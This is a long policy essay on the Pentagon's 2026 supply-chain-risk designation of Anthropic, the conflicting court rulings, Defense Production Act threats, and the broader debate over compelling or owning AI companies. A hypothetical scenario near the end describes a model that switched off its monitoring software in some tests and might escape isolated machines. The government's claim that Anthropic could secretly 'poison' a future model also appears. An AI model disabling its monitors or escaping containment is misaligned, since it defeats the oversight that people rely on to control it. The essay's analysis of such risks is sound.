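The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the two sides reached that point.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute over usage limits began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made "any lawful use" a mandatory term in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic still refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

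Anthropic doubted Claude's reliability, and it also argued that dropping these two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." Amodei said the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law already restricts what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no sign that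 Anthropic had tried to stop it.

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable." He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits.

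Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He never issued the DPA order.

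OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement reflected its opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. It also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater." If OpenAI described the contract accurately, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits as long as they largely followed existing law and the vendor could not add to them.

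### The designation and its effects

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts on security grounds. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3 under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal purchasing of information technology. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

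The commercial damage went well beyond the $200 million agreement. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that a lasting ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

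The government changed its explanation during the lawsuits. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not access, change or disable a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it.

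### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. The two courts have since reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both bans |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
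| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2 to 1 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as quoted in Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit weighed the harm differently in April, setting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names the judges as Henderson, Katsas and Rao. The same three judges decided the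 case in September.

Lin's August ruling did not rest only on retaliation. She also found several problems with how the Pentagon had acted:

- It gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to answer before punishing it.
- Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract.
- It did not explain why milder measures would fail, as section 3252 requires.
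- It admitted that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors all business with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI supplier.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The 2018 act has similar wording but uses "any person" instead of "adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

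Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. He considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems was a security risk.

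Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits the rest of the definition better, because the words before "manipulate" describe sabotage, malice and the theft of data. On the majority's reading, a software company that limited how many soldiers could use its program might also be a supply chain risk. But the majority can fairly point out that a weapon may fail at the wrong moment whatever the supplier's motives.

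The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. That is in tension with Lin's ruling, though the two courts did not review exactly the same acts. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott covering contractors' private business, while the D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it could not forbid a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll.

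On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit pending the outcome of the D.C. Circuit case.

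### Can a supplier be both a risk and indispensable?

Amodei objected in February that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other implied that Claude was essential. Lin later relied on the same contradiction.

The Pentagon could have argued without contradiction that it depended on Claude and that this dependence made Anthropic a risk, because Anthropic could restrict how Claude was used. The Pentagon could then end its dependence on Anthropic's permission either by using the DPA to remove the limits or by no longer using Claude. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act fits this argument because, under that reading, the supplier's motive does not matter.

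But the Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic might become a saboteur, which is much harder to reconcile with the DPA threat, because nobody would sensibly order a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war. Other evidence also casts doubt on the saboteur claim. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

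The argument about dependence also cannot justify the breadth of the bans. The Pentagon does not become less dependent on Claude when a housing regulator stops using it, or when an aircraft manufacturer stops using it to write advertisements. Those measures make more sense as punishment, or as a warning to other suppliers.

### Attempts to protect companies that refuse

Congress has considered protecting companies in Anthropic's position. In March, the House committee voted 25 to 16 to reject Liccardo's amendment against blacklisting. The amendment covered only uses that could harm Americans, so a company could probably have relied on it when refusing domestic surveillance, but less easily when refusing to help build autonomous weapons for use abroad.

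*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July 30 hearing before Lin, mentions a later, narrower proposal in a defense bill for the next fiscal year. It would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Congress had not passed its main defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 by December 9.

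How much such a rule would help Larkfield depends on which statute Congress amended. If the rule applied only to section 3252, the department could still use the 2018 act, as the D.C. Circuit has allowed. Even a rule that covered both statutes would not require the department to renew Larkfield's contract.

### Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the government took an interest in who ran Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading AI models. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy and that the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening Nvidia's board with the Defense Production Act to get Huang back.

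A Pentagon official told Cook that the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael had made such a proposal. President Trump did say that he had contacted the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. His statement confirms that the government pressed Nvidia, but not that anyone mentioned the DPA. The public evidence on that point consists of anonymous sources and an official denial.

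The DPA could not have restored Huang directly, because section 101(a) excludes employment contracts. But according to Cook, an unnamed administration official told the Post that the Pentagon could use the act to make Nvidia do more military work, at the expense of its profits.

Rated orders could put military chips ahead of civilian ones, but the Pentagon would have to place real orders for approved programs. If the Pentagon paid the usual prices, Nvidia would lose money mainly when the orders displaced more profitable sales or drove customers to competitors. The Pentagon would have trouble speeding up production, because TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, has no duty to obey American rated orders at its plants in Taiwan.

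If the orders had arrived just after the board refused to reinstate Huang, Nvidia could have argued that they were a pretext. The government would have answered that the military needed the chips, and judges usually defer to such claims. But a board that gives in to a threat never receives an order, so no judge examines the military need. The exclusion of employment contracts therefore prevents a president from ordering a company to keep an executive but does much less to stop him from bargaining for the same result.

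### A request to pause research

Some official requests carry no stated threat. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

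The companies said in their December 5 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause. These measures were part of what the NSA reportedly wanted, but the companies might have taken them anyway, since both rely on that cryptography and have an interest in keeping an attack on it secret.

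The government would have trouble turning the request into an order. It can classify information that it owns or controls, but a private company's own mathematical discovery does not normally qualify. The Invention Secrecy Act lets it keep a patent application secret, but only if someone files one. Export controls might stop the companies from sending technical details abroad, but would not stop researchers in California from working on the problem. A DPA allocation order to take away the computing capacity would face the same objections as an order to stop any other training run.

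In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after public protests. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and some never sent their papers.

A request to Anthropic in 2026 is harder to treat as purely voluntary. The company was still fighting the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and in June the government had used an export control to restrict two of its models. Those facts could put pressure on Anthropic even if an NSA official mentioned neither. Still, an agency's power alone doesn't make its request a threat. If the companies can refuse without penalty, the government is only asking for help with a problem it is responsible for solving.

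### Government shareholdings

A government can also gain influence by becoming a shareholder. The company formally agrees to such a deal, but it may not feel free to refuse.

On August 7, 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan, who kept his job, met Trump a few days later. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would take almost 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

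The government's shares gave it little control over Intel because it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel probably agreed to the deal largely because of the unpaid grants and the president's hostility, though it would be hard to prove how much each mattered.

Officials can get more control from a single special share. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share" as a condition of approving the sale. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. The government paid no market price for this veto because the companies needed its permission for the takeover.

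The Pentagon relied on section 303 of the DPA to buy shares in MP Materials, but the section does not mention shares, so the legal basis for such purchases is uncertain. The Pentagon can argue that buying newly issued shares gives a mining company the cash to build a plant. The argument is weaker for a leading AI company that can easily raise money elsewhere, and it fails if the government buys existing shares from investors, because the company then receives nothing. Lawfare associates state ownership with cronyism and inefficiency, and both become more likely when officials can choose which companies to invest in.

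When Trump said in October that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he was describing a possible negotiation, whereas Senator Sanders proposed a tax. If the government bought 10 percent of Larkfield's shares, all ordinary, it would pay $5.6 billion. The founders' shares carry ten votes each, so the government would get about 5 percent of the votes and could not outvote the founders on anything.

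The agreement that came with the shares could matter much more. It might require Larkfield to accept all lawful uses, or to ask permission before moving its weights abroad. Larkfield's managers would also know that the government, their new shareholder, could award contracts, restrict exports and investigate the company. Rival AI companies would have reason to worry too, since the government would profit if it favored Larkfield over them.

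Few people could challenge such a deal in court. Larkfield would have trouble arguing that the deal was a taking after agreeing to it. Its other shareholders might lack standing to sue, and the lawsuit over AIG ended for that reason.

### When a threat breaks the law

The main constitutional limit on informal pressure comes from free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban the books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers also visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court called the notices "thinly veiled threats" and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

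The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. In one meeting, she allegedly offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it cooperated. The justices unanimously let the case proceed, because an official may not use threats against a third party to punish speech she could not punish directly.

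Officials may still criticize a company, argue with it and try to persuade it. To separate persuasion from coercion, courts look at four things:

- the official's words and tone
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company understood the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

Anthropic had unusually good evidence on all four. Hegseth set a deadline, named the penalties and had the power to impose at least some of them. He and Trump then attacked the company's views in public posts. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract negotiation involved no speech. Anthropic still lost its speech claim in the D.C. Circuit.

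Most companies would have less evidence to show a judge. An official can make the same point privately, without naming a penalty, and the company may prefer keeping the government as a large customer to suing it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, largely because they could not show that the government had caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before officials contacted them.

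Winning a ruling about coercion may not bring compensation either. After *Vullo* went back to the lower courts, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

These cases also protect only speech. If the department threatened to blacklist Larkfield unless it stopped criticizing autonomous weapons, Larkfield would have a strong claim under *Vullo*. If the department privately threatened it over the usage limits alone, Larkfield would first have to persuade a court that the limits or its reasons for them were expression. A threat to make Nvidia rehire an executive, or to make a company sell shares, would be even harder to challenge under these cases.

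Larkfield could argue that it signed the agreement under duress, which sometimes lets a party out of a contract. But a threat to do something lawful usually does not count as duress, and the department may lawfully take its business elsewhere. Larkfield would have a better case if the department had threatened something it had no power to do, such as barring contractors from doing any business with the company. Larkfield would also need evidence of what the official said, so its lawyers should take notes at the meeting and send the department a written summary the same day.

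## Arguments for and against compelling AI companies

A government may have the legal power to compel an AI company and still be wrong to use it. Supporters of compulsion usually appeal to national security, democratic control, public ownership or safety, but they want different things. Those who fear losing a war want a working model quickly, those who fear the power of billionaires want to take their shares, and those who fear the model itself may not want anybody to run it.

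### National security

The security argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will largely decide who wins future wars.
2. A private company may withhold it.
3. Buying it, or regulating the company, takes too long.

Anyone who accepts all three has a good reason to want a power to compel.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for AI's military importance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a startup and predicted that the government would take charge within a few years, though he expected most companies to join more or less willingly. American Security Project's *Is the Pentagon Overstepping with its Threats to Anthropic?* quotes a Pentagon official who said in February 2026 that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." According to CNAS's *Setting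 the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the department believes it must have the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of its competitors.

Even if AI decides wars, access to a particular company's model may not be decisive. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a leading lab, says the top labs overtake each other within weeks, and in early 2026 put their lead over Chinese labs at about seven months. If the Pentagon switched to the second-best American model, it would probably still be ahead of China. The Pentagon could reply that small advantages matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, which jhallard accepts. It could also reply that switching is slow, since President Trump gave it six months to phase out Claude.

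Companies also seldom withhold a model altogether. Anthropic, for example, refused two uses of a model that was already running on classified networks. The department has more reason to fear that all capable suppliers will refuse the same use at once. That briefly looked possible in February, when Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would share Anthropic's red lines and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of support. But within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI accepted a contract for all lawful purposes. The department got most of what it wanted through an ordinary purchase, faster than a court could have enforced a DPA order.

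Compulsion may be quick the first time, but jhallard calls access to a finished model "a depreciating asset," because rivals will have a better one within a few months. The department would have to keep issuing orders, though this would hardly matter in a three-week war. The security argument therefore supports a narrow power to demand an existing model in a real emergency, when no willing supplier has one nearly as good. It gives little support to using the DPA to win a peacetime contract dispute.

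### Democratic control

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic." He said the Pentagon would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed, as Lawfare reports. He argues that the public elects people to decide how the military uses force, and that an unelected chief executive should not overrule them through a contract.

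Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts much of this. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. But he does not think this lets the government force a company to sell: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the contract, and the Pentagon can find another supplier.

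When voters permit something, they have not necessarily decided that anyone capable of supplying it must do so. Executions, for example, are lawful in about half of the American states, but several drug companies refuse to supply drugs for them. States have mostly responded by looking for other suppliers or other methods. Michael could answer that a prison can replace a drug more easily than the Pentagon can replace a leading AI model. That would be a good answer if only one company had such a model, but several do.

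Michael's argument also depends on Congress having made the relevant policy. Few statutes govern military AI, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes a system that relies largely on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment." Surveillance law dates from before software could monitor millions of people at once, so a contract for "all lawful uses" permits more than it once would have. Rozenshtein pointed out in a Lawfare podcast that the Pentagon can also rewrite its guidance after a company has signed a contract.

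Where Congress has not set rules, removing a company's limits on how its AI is used mostly transfers the decision to a defense secretary, who is unelected, as the company's executives are. Supporters of compulsion can fairly say that voters have no say over who runs Anthropic but can replace the president who appointed the secretary, although voters can't judge a use of AI that the government keeps secret.

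Rozenshtein wants Congress to settle the question. It could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public gets to know about their use. He argues on practical grounds that Anthropic's refusal can't long restrain the government, which can get an unrestricted model from someone else, and that only a statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

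Rozenshtein also considers a hypothetical case in 2029, in which a president whose politics differ from Trump's is in office and xAI refuses to let the government use its models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who cheered Anthropic's refusal might want that president to be free to drop xAI. Rozenshtein would let the president drop the company but not force it to do the work.

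Congress might do nothing. Members proposed several safeguards in 2026, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines, but these bind no one unless enacted. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse, so that congressional inaction would block a use instead of permitting it. The military could reasonably object that a deadlocked Congress might deny it a tool that most members support.

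### Public ownership

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes taking half of the companies' stock. He argues that the public deserves a share of the gains because AI learned from the public's work, and that voting shares would give the public influence over a dangerous technology that a few billionaires now control.

Every inventor draws on common knowledge, though, and nobody asks novelists for half their royalties because they learned from other people's books. Sanders replies that AI companies mostly took the material without permission or payment. If so, a court could order them to pay the particular writers and artists they owe. His comparison with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska also has a weakness, because oil that one company pumps is no longer available to anyone else, while a book is still available after someone reads it. The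 comparison is a better argument for taxing very large profits than for owning the companies.

His claim about influence faces an objection that is harder to answer. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that a government with a large stake would want the companies to grow, and might weaken regulations or suppress competition to help them. They think Norway's oil investments have made it slower to act on climate change. They would instead raise the money through taxes, and seek influence by building a public AI model that private companies had to match. Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, though it is well behind the leading models.

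Senator Bernie Sanders' bill tries to limit politicians' direct control over the shares held by its proposed AI sovereign wealth fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

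That does not remove the conflict of interest, because the fund might pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If the commission wanted to delay a risky model, voters would have a financial reason to object. The payments would cost about $350 billion a year, or 5 percent of the fund. Companies that lose money can't pay dividends that large, so the commission might have to sell shares, and it would lose shareholder votes with each sale.

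Support for public stakes crosses party lines. President Trump has also proposed one, without explaining how large it should be or how the government would use it (Fortune, 2026). In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) goes further than either man. He would take the companies and pay their owners nothing, because he considers control of AI "a sovereignty question." If AI is as dangerous as he thinks, paying dividends from it is a strange response, since governments don't give citizens a share of the profits from nuclear weapons.

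*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) supports public ownership if the companies fail commercially but still have something valuable to offer the public. Seizing a failing company would deter fewer investors and cost less than seizing a successful one. Anthropic's successful share offering in November suggests that commercial failure is not imminent.

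### Stopping or securing a dangerous model

The safety argument is that some models could cause a catastrophe, competing companies will not hold those models back, and only the state can stop every company at once or protect the weights from foreign spies. The AI strategist Charles Jennings wanted the United States "to nationalize key parts of AI" as early as 2023 and proposed a Humane AI Commission, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

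Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He opposes a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

His account also supports the claim that companies can't solve the problem alone. Even if most of them behave well, he writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can choose to slow down, but forecasters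 at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Only a government can impose the same delay on every AI developer, but it doesn't need to own the companies to do so. It can order a company to stop a training run without taking its shares or model weights. If it seizes a dangerous model instead, the model still exists, and the government may be tempted to use it.

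Protecting model weights from spies is a better reason for direct government involvement, because intelligence agencies have information and powers that no company has. But the agencies could guard Larkfield's weights without running the company, much as police can guard a bank.

### A check on the executive

The most serious argument against compulsion is that it could remove an obstacle to an abusive government. A president who wanted to spy on millions of people once needed thousands of analysts, any of whom might refuse, resign or call a journalist. If 20 people with a good model can do the work of 2,000, far fewer people are in a position to object. A company's refusal replaces some of that protection. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defense except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries."

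Rozenshtein's point about other suppliers is a strong reply, because a government that can buy the same thing from another company has lost very little. The moral judgment of a company's founders is an unreliable safeguard. Founders who refuse to help with surveillance may later refuse to help enforce civil rights, and voters can't remove them.

A company's ability to refuse can still be a useful check, even if it is not an absolute one. Anthropic's refusal made a dispute over secret military systems public, prompted a lawsuit and led members of Congress to propose rules. None of this would have happened if the department could have ordered the company to comply. An official would also find it harder to get an improper order past four companies with different owners than past one company that the government controls. This is a strong objection to government ownership and forced retraining,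 but a weaker one to priority service, where the department gets the same model sooner and on the usual terms.

### Fewer investors and fewer engineers

A company that expects the government to seize what it builds may build less, or build elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield can spend $5 billion to build a data center worth $5.5 billion, and investors see a 10 percent chance that the government will take it.

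| Compensation if the government takes it | Expected value to investors | Worth building for $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.95 billion | No |
| Half its value | $5.23 billion | Yes |
| Its full value | $5.5 billion | Yes |

The risk to investment therefore depends largely on what the government pays. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would do the most damage, while a taking at full market value might do little. A blacklisted company also receives no compensation, so blacklisting could frighten investors more than eminent domain does. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in February that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to them.

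Anthropic's value has risen sharply since Hegseth threatened the company, which does not support the gloomiest predictions. But he never issued the DPA order, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would respond to an actual seizure.

Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. Moving would be difficult for a company that needs American chips and data centers, and the Dutch intervention in Nexperia suggests that its new host government might intervene too. Huddleston warns that foreign governments could copy the Pentagon and threaten to blacklist American companies that refuse their demands.

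The loss of staff could matter more than the loss of money. If the government forced a lab to train out a model's refusals, jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to leave first, because the order would undo their work and many are rich enough to quit. The company would then lose the people best able to notice if the altered model was dangerous. Others might stay but work shorter hours and spend more time writing memos to protect themselves.

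The government's supporters can point out that signing an open letter is easier than resigning, and that some engineers would be proud to work on defense. Labs also use AI for more and more of their research, so a government that held the best models might need fewer people, though it would still need some people it could trust to check the work.

### Whether the state would be more careful

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, notes that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for central control or state ownership. That alone doesn't make the calls wrong, since governments took control of nuclear weapons and few people would prefer to have companies compete to sell them.

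The US government's record with nuclear power is mixed. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, largely because critics thought the commission was too lenient with the industry it was promoting. A government that owned Larkfield would have the same conflict of interest. But the US Navy, with strict training and an unusually powerful safety office, has run reactors on ships since the 1950s without a reactor accident.

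Governments also lose secrets, so model weights stored on a government server could leak. In 2017, hackers published tools that had apparently come from the National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states soon used one of them in attacks that disrupted hospitals and shipping companies around the world.

Government control would remove some commercial pressure to release models early, but military pressure might replace it. Secrecy could also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they can publish what they find. A classified program would probably give fewer people access and let them publish less. Whether government control would be safer depends mostly on whether someone independent of the people running the program could stop the program.

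### An order to supply a model its makers think is unsafe

Suppose hackers are shutting down hospitals, and Larkfield has an unreleased model that is better than any other model at finding the flaws they are exploiting. But in 3 of 200 tests, the model switched off the software monitoring it. Congress has passed a law that lets the president demand any finished model in a cyber emergency, in return for full compensation. The president orders Larkfield to supply this one. The order is lawful, but Larkfield's engineers think the model is unsafe.

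This is plausible, since Amodei's November essay lists pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety measures. The arguments for and against compulsion lead to different conclusions.

| Concern | Should Larkfield have to supply the model? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Yes | A safer model that is nearly as good |
| Democratic control | Yes, because Congress has decided | Officials who haven't seen the test results |
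| Public ownership | It gives no clear answer | |
| Safety | It depends on who judges the risk better | An independent test |
| Abuse of power | Only for this emergency | A vague emergency with no end date |
| Loss of staff | Probably not | Engineers who agree to help |

This case weakens the safety argument for compulsion the most, because its supporters want the state to stop reckless companies, and here the company wants to wait while the state wants to go ahead. They have to assume that officials will usually be more cautious than engineers, which may not be true in an emergency.

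Larkfield's engineers know most about how likely the model is to misbehave. At the rate seen in the tests, a department that ran 500 tasks a month should expect seven or eight failures. But elected officials have a better claim to decide whether to accept that risk to get the hospitals working again. To weigh the risk of failures against the harm from the attack, the engineers need to know how bad the attack is, and the officials need to see the tests.

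The Challenger disaster shows what can happen when a customer pressures engineers. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. NASA officials objected, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had the right to decide whether to launch, but it decided badly, partly because people in authority had discouraged the engineers who had the evidence.

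Larkfield might also be wrong or insincere. If a company could escape any order by calling its model unsafe, it could veto every use it disliked. An independent evaluator who could examine the model within a day or two would make that harder.

The best law for this case would let the government demand the model's files, but only after Larkfield had handed over its test results and a senior official had accepted the risk in writing. The department would have to run the model on isolated machines and delete its copy when the emergency ended. If the evaluator found that the model could escape those machines, the order should lapse, because the president would then be accepting a risk on behalf of the whole world to solve a problem in American hospitals. No engineer should have to help, since the government could get the files without forcing the people who made them to work on a project they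 believe is dangerous.

### Licensing, testing and a power to block

Congress could address many of these concerns without forcing a company to supply anything. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of the most advanced models, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which companies can't sell without meeting binding safety rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. A fine of 1 percent would cost Anthropic about $324 million, far more than any fine under the DPA.

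Several proposals to let the government block AI models followed in the autumn. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Amodei's November essay went further (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

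| Proposal | What the government could block | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators, September | The release of certain unsafe models | A challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, October | The release or use of a model that imminently threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people | A judge in Washington, D.C., would have to agree |
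| Amodei's principles, November | Release, internal use and training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable | A defined administrative process |

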